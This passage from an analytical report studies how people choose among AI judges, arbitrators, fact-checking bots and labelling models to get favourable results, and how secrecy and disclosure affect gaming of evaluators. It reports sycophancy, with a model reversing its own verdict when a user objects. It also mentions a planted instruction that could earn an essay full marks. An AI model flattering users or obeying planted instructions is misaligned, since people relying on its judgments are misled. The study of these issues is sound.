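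The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so every advocate would win about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the judge. They tested 20 judges, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate judge. The table lists six of them, with the share of verdicts that changed when the two sides' arguments switched places.

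| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 chat | 90% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, longer reasoning | 67% | 11% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

A party who can afford the better advocate should therefore prefer a more persuadable judge, like DeepSeek, and her opponent should prefer a less persuadable one, like Gemini. A company with a legal department could choose a persuadable model to judge disputes over its contracts, and anyone who tested that model for bias against consumers would find nothing wrong.

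Given arguments for both sides, GPT-5 nano decides almost at random, which is the only reason it looks hard to persuade. Reversing the order of the arguments changed most of its verdicts. When it received an argument for one side only, it was among the easiest models to persuade. Someone with a bad case might choose it because a nearly random verdict gives her better odds than a careful reading.

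A judge should be somewhat open to persuasion. Advocates did slightly better when they knew the real lawyers' arguments in the case, which suggests that legal content mattered as well as style. But experts had split on these cases, and a judge that sides with the stronger advocate nine times out of ten adds very little judgment of its own.

The study also shows that a private test can easily mislead the person who runs it. In another experiment, the judges first decided each case without arguments and then saw a single argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their decisions in 7% to 19% of trials, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning changed its decision in 93%. A landlord who tells a chatbot only her side of the dispute over the broken boiler may get a favourable verdict that the chatbot would reverse after reading the tenant's reply.

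Arguing with the chatbot afterwards can be even less informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given its own first decision followed by the opposing argument, it reversed the decision in 55% of trials with the longer reasoning setting and 66% with the shorter one. When it was given only the argument, the figures were 11% and 18%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In a real dispute, two users want opposite things, and this advantage largely disappears.

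### An AI arbitrator that both sides must accept

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers an AI Arbitrator for low-value, two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the AAA developed it with a McKinsey subsidiary and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The AI Arbitrator summarises each side's submissions and lets the parties check the summaries. It then assesses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and signs the final version. The AAA expects a case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, and its trials suggest savings of at least 35%.

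Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), parties who select the process consent to a preliminary decision by the AI Arbitrator. If either side refuses, a human arbitrator hears the case. Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

This arrangement leaves little room for forum shopping. The parties can choose only between the AAA's system and a person, not among several models, and either side can veto the system. The human arbitrator can also correct a biased draft if she reviews it carefully before signing.

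A veto limits how large a bias the other side can exploit, though it doesn't remove every bias. Suppose a builder claims $50,000 from a homeowner, and ordinary arbitration would cost the homeowner $10,000. The AI Arbitrator would save her about $3,500. If it makes her five percentage points less likely to win, the bias costs her $2,500 on average, and she may still sensibly agree to use it. If the bias is ten points, it costs her $5,000 on average, and she should refuse. The veto protects her only if she knows about the bias, which is a good reason to publish it.

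Her veto also protects her less if she gives it up before any dispute arises, by agreeing to the AI Arbitrator in the original contract. A large contractor that writes the contracts for all its subcontractors could make this a standard term. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* expects such clauses to evolve, and suggests that businesses with many similar disputes may run pilots to track cost, speed and the quality of awards. Those businesses would also learn from the pilots which side tends to win.

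A party may also be able to predict the AI Arbitrator's decision with the AAA's Resolution Simulator. BriefGlance's *AAA's AI Arbitration Platform Wins Awards, Signals Shift in Dispute Resolution* mentions this tool, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision. If its decisions resemble the AI Arbitrator's, a party could run her case through it and agree to use the AI Arbitrator only if she won the simulation. Her opponent could do the same and refuse if the simulation went against him. If both tested their case and trusted the results, they would mostly agree to use the AI Arbitrator when the likely loser cared more about saving time and money than about the chance of doing better with a human arbitrator.

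Consent rules can't protect parties who don't know a model is being used. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a consumer accused a human AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. Under the AAA's guidance, arbitrators should exercise independent judgment and disclose the tools they use. An arbitrator who used a model without disclosing it would be choosing that model for both parties, and neither would know to object to its biases.

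### Republicans ask Grok, Democrats ask Perplexity

On the social network X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. The two main options are Grok, owned by the same company as X, and Perplexity, an AI search engine. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity.

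Grok's developers had publicly promoted it as a chatbot that was "not woke", but Republicans who hoped it would side with them were often disappointed. Both bots rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. They contradicted each other, with one rating the post true and the other false, 13.6% of the time. The remaining disagreements were milder. A user who dislikes one bot's clear verdict will therefore seldom get the opposite verdict from the other.

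Someone who only wants the truth would also struggle to tell which bot is better. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study used 188 posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises its result as 57.9% agreement between Grok-3 and a fact-checker, compared with 59.3% between fact-checkers.

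### An experiment with a left bot and a right bot

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (July 2026), He, Horne and Nevo reported what people do when the choice is explicit. They built two fact-checking bots from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and wrote from a left-leaning point of view, and the other did the same on the right. Both also had to consult a fact-checking source, such as Snopes, where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a bot and rated it again.

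In the second of two studies, 293 Americans chose between a left and a right bot. They saw no political labels, only examples of the news outlets each bot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, as did 75.4% of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right bot and more than a third chose the left.

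The choice of bot had a small effect on accuracy. Across the two studies, the left bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right bot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. Someone who picked the right bot instead of the left one could expect a few more wrong answers, mostly true headlines that it failed to confirm.

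When a bot mistakenly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as it rose when a bot correctly confirmed a true headline. Mistakes about false headlines had a smaller effect, raising trust in them by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second.

Both bots gave the correct verdict most of the time, whichever party it helped, and participants mostly accepted it. Using a bot that shared their politics therefore did not protect people from unwelcome news. In the first study, in which all 412 participants used both bots, political distance from the bot made a modest difference, and only when the bot confirmed a true headline that suited the other side. The bots' sources and tone differed much more than their verdicts did. Bots without access to professional fact-checks might have disagreed far more often, which would have made the choice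 between them matter more.

### Strategy, habit or trust?

These choices look like forum shopping, but they could also come from habit or trust. A strategic user wants a particular verdict, so she would switch bots from one claim to the next, or ask both and show her friends only the answer she liked. Someone acting out of habit uses whichever bot is most convenient. Someone acting out of trust wants an accurate answer and believes her side's bot is more likely to give it.

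Trust is a more natural explanation for the choices of participants in the experiment than a desire for particular answers. They could not pick a different bot for each claim, because they had to use one bot for all eight headlines, half of them true and half false. They also received the same payment whatever the bot decided. Trust would also explain why many moderates and conservatives chose the left bot, since they may have had more confidence in the outlets on its list.

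Trust also seems to matter on X. In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. People who discount an answer because of the model that wrote it are at least considering that model's reliability.

Habit and convenience probably also matter, since Grok is part of X and answers quickly. In a sample of requests from early 2026, Wack and Warren found that Grok typically replied within a minute. Corrections from Community Notes, which are written by X's users, typically appeared more than seven hours after the first request to Grok, and most of the posts never received one.

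Some users do seem to want replies they can use against other people. Wack and Warren had a language model sort the requests, and it classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some of these users tagged the bot to mock whoever wrote the post. That is close to strategic use, but it does not show that they chose Grok because they expected it to agree with them. Users who asked both bots about the same post and then quoted only one would be better evidence, but neither study reports how many did that.

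### Choosing the model that labels the data

Scientists have a stronger motive to shop for a model, because journals are more likely to publish a statistically significant result. Many social scientists now use language models to label large collections of text. A researcher may, for example, ask whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A model labels each sentence as left or right, and a regression tests whether the parties differ. The researcher picks the model and writes the prompt, and readers usually see only the model and prompt she reports.

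Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the term LLM hacking for wrong conclusions, intended or not, that result from a researcher's choices, such as which model or prompt to use. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models and 199 prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels, which they treated as the truth, and once with the models' labels.

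At least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no effect in the human labels. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%. Because a sceptical reviewer might object to an obscure or outdated model, the team repeated the exercise with only the seven best models and could still produce a false effect for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

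The 94.4% partly reflects the number of attempts. Each task had at least five prompts, so 18 models gave at least 90 combinations. At the usual 5% threshold, 90 independent tests of a non-existent effect would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. This comparison is rough because the models all label the same texts, so their errors are not independent, but a researcher who tries 90 combinations and reports the best one will still usually find a significant result.

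Even a single combination, chosen without looking at the results, found a false effect for 26% to 33% of these hypotheses on average, depending on the model, compared with about 5% for a sound test. An honest researcher who uses one good model can therefore easily publish a false finding, and readers can't tell her apart from someone who tried every combination.

To create a false difference between two parties, the researcher needs a model that wrongly labels sentences as right-wing more often in one party's manifesto than in the other's. If the model labels too many sentences as right-wing in both manifestos, the errors may largely cancel out. A published finding that a model labels the same words differently depending on who wrote them would therefore be more useful to her than a finding that it leans right overall.

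Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 safeguards that require some human labels. The safeguards differ in how the researcher selects texts for people to label, combines human labels with the model's, and picks the model. Using 100 human labels and no model kept the rate of false effects to about 10%. Adding the model's labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30% and 38%. Statistical corrections for the model's errors could lower it to the expected 5%, but they increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the overall risk of a wrong conclusion by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

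These safeguards are for researchers who want the right answer. To guard against those who want a particular answer, the team recommends that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report the results from every combination they tried.

### What trying several models is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a user can gain by trying several models and keeping the best result. Suppose each model's score is the true merit of the submission plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. The user does not know in advance which model will be generous. If she tries k models and keeps the highest score, her expected bonus, in standard deviations of the error, is

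bonus = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that one error is smaller than x. Raising Φ(x) to the power k−1 gives the chance that all the other errors are smaller, so that x is the largest. The factor k appears because any of the k models could be the most generous.

| Models tried | Expected bonus in standard deviations |
|---|---|
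| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If a cover letter deserves 6.0 out of 10 and the standard deviation of the errors is half a point, the best of three scores will average about 6.4 and the best of ten about 6.8. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts.

Users gain less from picking the most favorable of several models when the models share biases. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain is about 30% smaller than with independent errors, falling to 0.60 standard deviations for three models and 1.09 for ten.

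Users gain more from choosing among models when they can keep the winning result, rather than only the winning model. A researcher keeps the labels, including any lucky errors, and so gets the full gain. A company that tests models on old disputes and then names one in its contracts must rely on that model's decisions in new disputes. If half the variance in its test results came from stable leanings and half from luck, only half the gain will carry over, or about 0.77 standard deviations for the best of ten models.

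If a published list accurately describes the leanings of ten models, the user can go straight to the most favourable one and get the full bonus of 1.54 standard deviations in a single try. Her account history will contain no discarded runs for an auditor to find, and she can truthfully say that she used only one model.

No real list is that accurate for every task, and the judges' biases described earlier often changed with the model version and the material. If the published leanings have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual ones, the user gains half as much from the list, about 0.77, which is slightly less than she could gain by trying three models herself. A mediocre list is more useful to someone who gets only one attempt. For people who can run unlimited private tests, it mainly saves time and hides the fact that they shopped around for a model.

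### Lotteries, panels, consent and naming the model in advance

The table compares the remedies under the same assumptions. It gives the chooser's expected bonus, in standard deviations, when there are ten possible models and a panel's decision is the average of its members' scores.

| Who chooses, and how | If nobody knows the leanings | If the chooser knows them |
|---|---|---|
| One side, after trying all ten | 1.54 | 1.54 |
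| One side, naming one model in advance | 0 | 1.54 |
| One side, naming a panel of three in advance | 0 | 1.07 |
| A lottery that draws one model | 0 | 0 |
| A lottery that draws a panel of three | 0 | 0 |

Naming the model in advance stops a user from trying ten models and reporting only one. It doesn't stop a user who has already read which model is likely to give the answer she wants, and it may even make her choice look more respectable. A researcher could pre-register the model most likely to support her theory without breaking any rule. Reporting results from several models is a better test, because readers can then see that a finding is fragile if it appears with only one of them.

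A panel of models offers limited protection if one side picks the members. A company that chose the three friendliest of ten models would keep about 70% of the advantage it would get from choosing only the friendliest. The random draw is therefore the more important half of the Athenian idea, because it removes the company's advantage even when the models' leanings are published.

Choosing a single model by lottery is fair on average, but in a particular case a party may draw the one model that leans strongly against her. Averaging the answers of a panel of models reduces this risk. If the models' errors are independent, the standard deviation is 0.58 times as large with three models as with one, and 0.32 times as large with ten.

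Neither remedy helps against a bias that all the models share. Individual biases cancel out in a large panel only if they point in different directions. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an enormous panel keeps 71% of a single model's spread. In the Lemon cases, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each ruled for the company at least 94 times out of 99, so a customer who thought they were too strict would gain almost nothing from a draw between them. The Kleros team asks whether large panels might make challenge procedures unnecessary, but the parties would still need a way to challenge the pool, because whoever chooses its models can tilt the result.

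Joint consent suits disputes best because the two sides have opposite interests, but it works only if both know how the models are biased. If only the company knows that a model favours companies, the customer's consent protects her no better than if the company had chosen alone. The two sides could combine the remedies by agreeing on a pool of models after the dispute arises and letting a lottery choose the panel. This would cost little more than using one model, although a customer with a $60 complaint would probably need a consumer group to examine the pool for her.

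Research has no opposing party to give or refuse consent. A journal could fill that role by drawing an extra model from a public list after the paper arrives and asking the author to relabel the data with it. The author would not know which model the journal would draw, so she would have less reason to look for one that gave the answer she wanted.

X could show the answers of two bots whenever someone asks for one. This is more practical than assigning fact-checkers to readers at random, which nobody can do and few readers would accept. On most posts the second answer would add little, but on about one in seven, readers would see one bot call the post true and the other call it false, a disagreement they would never discover if they only asked their favourite.

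## When secrecy protects an evaluator and when it backfires

Lotteries and panels restrict who can pick the judge. A college or employer that keeps its own judge still has to decide how strict to be with people who may be gaming it and whether to tell them the rule. Research on strategic classification shows that these decisions depend on each other, because secrecy tends to protect a rule designed for honest applicants but damage one designed for applicants who fake.

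### A college with a cut-off

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game in which the evaluator publishes a rule and each person then decides whether to change her features. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils based on the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

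A person whose true features are x displays the features y that leave her best off:

best response = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is the rule's verdict on someone who displays y, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2 to her. The cost of making x look like y is c(x, y), which is zero if she changes nothing. She fakes only if that cost is less than 2. Faking never changes the verdict she deserves. The evaluator wants its verdicts on what people display to match the verdicts they deserve, so it has to predict the faking before it picks the rule.

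Suppose a college wants to admit everyone with a true score of at least 6 out of 10. It has 100 applicants with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, so 40 of them qualify. Each faked point costs 1, so nobody fakes more than two. (Hardt and colleagues have people stay put when the cost exactly equals the benefit. Here they fake, which keeps the numbers round.)

If the college publishes a cut-off of 6, everyone with a true score of 4 or more gets in, including 20 people who don't qualify. If it publishes a cut-off of 8, applicants below 6 can't reach it, those between 6 and 8 fake the missing points, and only the 40 qualified applicants get in. But 20 of them now have to fake, by one point on average, to get a place they deserved.

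Real rules use many features, and the best rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each set of features has its own price, as in the book example. They prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little and the estimate of their costs was rough.

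They considered secrecy unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from an evaluator's decisions. But they accepted that some evaluators might need it.

### The price of opacity

Now suppose the college uses the cut-off of 8 but keeps it secret, and applicants believe it is 6. Those between 4 and 6 fake their way up to 6 and fail. Those between 6 and 8 think they are safe, change nothing and fail too. The college loses half of its qualified applicants, although it picked the right rule.

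| Cut-off in use | What applicants believe | Unqualified people who get in | Qualified people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | No idea, so nobody fakes | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 7.9 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | No idea, so nobody fakes | 0 | 20 |

The lenient cut-off works best when applicants don't know what it is or are badly misinformed about it. The strict cut-off makes no errors when applicants know it, because qualified people then fake the points they are missing.

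Applicants who think the cutoff is 7.9 are almost right, but their mistake does as much damage as thinking it is 6. Each extra point takes effort, so they stop at the score they think they need and fall just short of the real cutoff. A guess that is slightly too high does far less harm. If applicants thought the cutoff was 8.1, only one qualified person would give up.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the accuracy that an evaluator loses through secrecy the price of opacity:

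price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f̂ is the rule people believe the evaluator uses. The first term is the share of people the evaluator misjudges when it uses f and they respond to f̂. The second is the share it misjudges when f is public. For a cut-off of 8 that applicants believe to be 6, the difference is 20% − 0%, or 20 percentage points. For a cut-off of 6 that they believe to be 5, it is 0% − 20%, or −20 points, so the evaluator misjudges fewer people by keeping the rule secret.

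Their main theorem gives a condition under which secrecy must hurt. Let E be the group of people who get a different verdict depending on whether they respond to the real rule or to their guess. In slightly simplified notation, the price of opacity is positive whenever

P(E) > 2 · err(f, f)

where P(E) is the share of people in the group. To see why, note that the evaluator judges everyone in E correctly under one policy and wrongly under the other. The ones it gets wrong under publication are part of its published error, so they can't exceed err(f, f). If E is more than twice that size, the people whom secrecy harms must outnumber the ones it puts right. With the cut-off of 8, the published error is zero, so secrecy hurts as soon as anyone's verdict changes. With the cut-off of 6, the theorem guarantees harm only if more than 40% of verdicts change.

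Ghalme and colleagues also prove that everyone in E would be accepted if the rule were published but is rejected when it is secret. Keeping a given rule secret can therefore only shrink the accepted group, which helps the evaluator if most of the people excluded by the secrecy are unqualified.

The team tested the idea on 20,222 requests from Prosper, a website where people lend money to one another. The lender used one of Hardt and colleagues' strict rules, and the researchers simulated the applicants. Each applicant saw some other requests and the lender's decisions on them, estimated the rule, and changed her own details to meet it. When applicants had only a few examples, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the drop was still about 4 points. Even applicants who had learned roughly what to change often stopped just short of the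 change they needed.

Real people may behave differently. In the Kenyan experiment, even the rule built to withstand manipulation was more accurate when it was secret. One likely reason is that the payment rose gradually with the app's estimate, so participants did not risk falling below a cut-off.

In the theory, much of the damage occurs because the evaluator doesn't know what people believe. If the college knew that everyone believed the cut-off was 6, it could secretly set it just above 6. The fakers would all stop at 6 and fail, and everyone above them would get in without faking. This would work better than any published cut-off, but only until applicants noticed that a 6 was not enough.

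### Rules that change over time

Evaluators usually revise their rules as they learn. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study an evaluator who judges people one at a time and learns after each decision whether it was right. They assume the worst case, in which an opponent picks the applicants who are hardest to judge correctly. Choosing the rule partly at random makes it harder for the opponent to pick such applicants, but the evaluator then has to decide when to reveal which rule was chosen.

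An evaluator that draws its rule at random can do very badly if people know only the odds of each rule when they respond. In one constructed case, it misjudges about one person in four indefinitely, although the best fixed rule would make few mistakes. The evaluator can do much better if it draws the rule first and shows it to each person before she responds. In one version, the guaranteed limit on how many more mistakes it makes than the best fixed rule rises only about fourfold when the number of people rises eightfold.

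Revealing the drawn rule helps because people who know the rule respond to it predictably, while the opponent still has to choose those people before the rule is drawn. The evaluator also benefits from occasionally accepting everyone, because nobody has a reason to fake in such a round and the evaluator sees what people are really like. An employer could get similar information by occasionally interviewing every applicant, whatever their scores.

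*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who never see the current rule, only earlier ones, as when universities publish last year's cut-offs. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the worst case, this kind of secrecy multiplies the evaluator's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

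Suppose a college has always favoured applicants with Latin and discovers that it should favour mathematics. Applicants have time to study only one. If γ is 0.9 and the college judges one applicant at a time, the new rule won't outweigh the old one in applicants' estimates until the college has used it seven times. The first seven good applicants therefore study Latin, and the college rejects them all. If it had announced the change, it would have lost none of them. Shao and colleagues' method for such an evaluator is to revise its rule less often, waiting for 12 mistakes before each revision when γ is 0.9.

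The evaluator also learns less from each mistake when its rule is secret. Under a public rule, someone who knows she can't pass usually has no reason to change her features, so the evaluator sees her true ones when it rejects her. If the rule is secret, she may misjudge it and change her features in vain, and the evaluator then has to guess what they were originally.

These are worst-case results, and they assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly if people knew it. An evaluator that had found such a rule could keep using it permanently, and people would eventually learn what they needed to know from past decisions. Secrecy about the current rule therefore does the most harm when the rule changes often, for example if an employer's screening model changes with every update.

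### Announcing several rules and using one

An evaluator can also disclose part of its rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the evaluator announces a set of possible rules and uses one of them. For example, a firm might say that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. The people in this model are cautious and change their features only if the change would get them accepted under every announced rule. In Hardt and colleagues' formula, f(y) becomes the worst verdict any of those rules would give.

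Suppose a firm tests candidates on either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates need 8 points in the tested topic to pass, and can cram two points in total. One candidate has 7 in both topics. Another has 7 in problem-solving and 3 in algorithms. If the firm announces problem-solving, both cram one point and pass. If it announces only that it will test one of the two topics, the first candidate raises both scores to 8 and passes. The second would need six more points to be sure of passing, so she changes nothing and fails. Announcing algorithms would also keep her out, but it would let in someone who was good only at algorithms.

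If the firm added a third possible topic, the first candidate would need three points, even if she also had a 7 in that topic, and she would give up too. Each added rule can only discourage more people. The first to drop out may be mostly unqualified and later ones mostly qualified, so a moderate amount of ambiguity can be best for accuracy.

On artificial data that suited the method, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one announced rule to 94.5% with two and 99.2% with three. The researchers also used employment data from Alabama, again with simulated responses, and gave the evaluator a range for each feature's weight. Accuracy levelled off at a moderate amount of ambiguity, and the program used no more even though it was allowed to. The ambiguity had to be built in from the start. When the researchers trained a rule for full disclosure and blurred its weights afterwards, accuracy fell towards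 50%, no better than chance.

Vagueness about the cut-off alone does much less. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that it makes faking harder but can't raise the best attainable accuracy. If the college uses a cut-off of 6 but announces that it lies between 6 and 8, cautious applicants aim for 8. Those below 6 can't reach 8, so the right 40 people get in. Publishing a cut-off of 8 would be just as accurate, and the 20 people who fake would have passed without faking because the real cut-off is 6.

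The researchers measure how ambiguity affects users by calculating the social burden, the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to be certain of acceptance. In the college example, it is half a point when the announced range is 6 to 8 and about 1.1 points when the range is 6 to 9. Adding rules to a given set of possible rules can never lower the burden. But an evaluator allowed more ambiguity can also choose a different rule, and in one experiment the burden fell at first and then rose moderately as the number of announced rules grew.

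Social burden does not include the stress of not knowing how an evaluator decides. *From Opacity to Transparency* suggests that openness about how an algorithm assesses job candidates may reduce their stress, but may also encourage them to present themselves opportunistically.

The benefits of ambiguity depend heavily on people being cautious. A candidate willing to gamble, with 7 in problem-solving and 3 in algorithms, would cram to gain one point in problem-solving and hope the firm tests that topic. If the firm picked the topic by tossing a coin, she would pass half the time.

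### When publication makes people improve

So far, applicants have raised their scores without becoming more qualified. If they gained the two points by studying instead, a published cut-off of 6 would be ideal. Those between 4 and 6 would learn enough to reach it, and all 60 people who got in would be qualified.

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* models an employer that considers both features that make a worker more productive, such as relevant training, and features that only correlate with being a good worker. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of glasses, which good applicants might be more likely to wear.

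While the rule is secret, good applicants with glasses have an advantage and can neglect their training. Once it is public, everyone puts on glasses, and the glasses no longer predict anything. Good applicants now have to train to stand out. Suppose the job is worth 2 to any applicant, and taking a demanding course leaves a good applicant worse off by 1 and a weak one by 3. Only good applicants will take the course, so the employer can hire those who took it and get better-trained staff. The good applicants who used to get the job because of their glasses still get it, but the course leaves them worse off by 1.

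This argument works even if faking takes almost no effort, because glasses that everyone can copy soon stop mattering. But the employer must be able to observe something that really improves performance and that weak applicants find too hard to match. The employer may not know at first which features meet both conditions. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) proposes that the evaluator try different rules and check whether people's actual results improve when they respond.

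Publication can therefore help the employer and hurt the applicants, the opposite of what people usually expect from transparency. The employer may still have reasons for secrecy that the model leaves out, such as privacy or competition.

### When some people can fake more cheaply

The strict cut-off worked because every applicant could fake the same number of points. Suppose instead that half of the college's applicants can fake two points and the other half can't fake any, perhaps because they can't afford coaching. True scores are spread evenly in both halves.

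| Published cut-off | Unqualified people who get in by faking | Qualified people who fail because they can't fake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |

The college makes ten mistakes whichever cut-off it picks, so its choice only determines who benefits or suffers from them. If it looks only at accuracy, it has no reason to avoid the cut-off of 8, even though everyone it then wrongly rejects comes from the half that can't fake. A cut-off of 8 for applicants who can fake and 6 for those who can't would remove the mistakes, but the college would have to know which applicants can fake.

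Two papers from 2019 brought this problem to the field's attention. According to Ghalme and colleagues, one paper, by Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, pointed out that manipulation may take more resources for some groups than for others, and the other, by Milli and her co-authors, studied the burden that a stricter standard places on people who were already qualified.

Secrecy creates another inequality, because some people can learn more about the rule than others. When the simulated applicants on Prosper had few examples to learn from, about half of the creditworthy ones who would have got a loan under the published rule failed to get one. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's real social network to work out which decisions each applicant could have learned about from her contacts. One applicant would have got a loan if she had changed nothing, but the lender had refused all but one of her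 contacts, so she misjudged the rule, altered her details and was refused. Publishing the rule would have helped her, though it wouldn't help someone who understands the rule but can't afford to meet it.

### What changes with language models

In the college example, applicants stop raising their scores at what they believe is the cut-off, because each further point takes effort. A chatbot can revise an essay again with almost no effort, so an applicant who uses one has no reason to stop. If everyone adds the full two points anyway, a cut-off of 8 admits the right people whether it is public or secret, and the price of opacity disappears. Hiding what the model favours can still matter, because applicants need to know which way to revise.

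AI advice may weaken that kind of secrecy too. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. The people asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 how to divide their effort among features such as education, income and debt. The chatbots did not see the scoring rule, but in most settings their advice raised scores about as much as the responses of theoretical applicants who knew roughly how it worked. In two settings, GPT-5's advice did better. The chatbots spread the effort more evenly across the features, which is sensible when the rule is unknown.

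Some of the effort went into real improvements, such as more education, so the higher scores did not come entirely from gaming. People can also easily guess that education and debt matter, but a chatbot would probably help less with a bias that few people would expect, such as the penalty for expressing uncertainty.

Raising the cut-off also has limits. If applicants can fake two points, the college needs a cut-off of 8. If they can fake five, it needs a cut-off of 11, but the scale stops at 10, and a cut-off of 10 would admit everyone whose honest score is 5 or higher. No cut-off works if a planted instruction can earn any essay full marks. The evaluator then has to remove such instructions or rely on something harder to fake, such as a supervised work sample.

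An employer would also struggle to copy Ahmadi and colleagues' evaluator by picking a language model at random and telling applicants which one it picked. That evaluator gains from announcing its rule because it can predict how people will respond to each rule. An employer that doesn't know what its models favour can't predict this, so naming the model might mainly help applicants tailor their applications to it.

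This ignorance is the biggest departure from the theory, which assumes that the evaluator chose its rule and knows what it is. Suppose the college's language model adds two points to every long essay. The college uses a cut-off of 6 and doesn't know about the added points. Half of the applicants at every level of ability naturally write long essays. The others could do so without extra effort, but don't know that it would help.

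| Who learns of the bias | What changes | Unqualified people who get in | Qualified people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Only the applicants | Everyone writes a long essay | 20 | 0 |
| Only the college | The cut-off rises to 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | Everyone writes a long essay, and the cut-off rises to 8 | 0 | 0 |

If only the applicants learn of the bias, the college makes twice as many mistakes. If only the college learns of it and raises the cut-off, it makes as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes are now rejections of qualified applicants who write briefly. If both sides know and respond, the college's decisions are correct, but every essay is long.

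The college could avoid the long essays by correcting for length, as AlpacaEval does, but only if it knew the size of the bonus. Raising the cut-off won't work either if the bonus varies from essay to essay, because no single cut-off would suit every applicant.

When researchers publish a bias, applicants can respond the same evening, while a college may have to wait until the next admissions round to change its procedure. Until then, the college is in the situation shown in the table's second row, where it makes the most mistakes. Researchers could shorten that period by telling the model's developer and its largest users first, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

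## What disclosure laws reveal and what they let evaluators withhold

Some laws don't let evaluators choose between openness and secrecy. These laws differ in what evaluators must disclose and to whom, and most help auditors more than they help people trying to game the result.

| Rule | Who learns what | Can a strategic user act on it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
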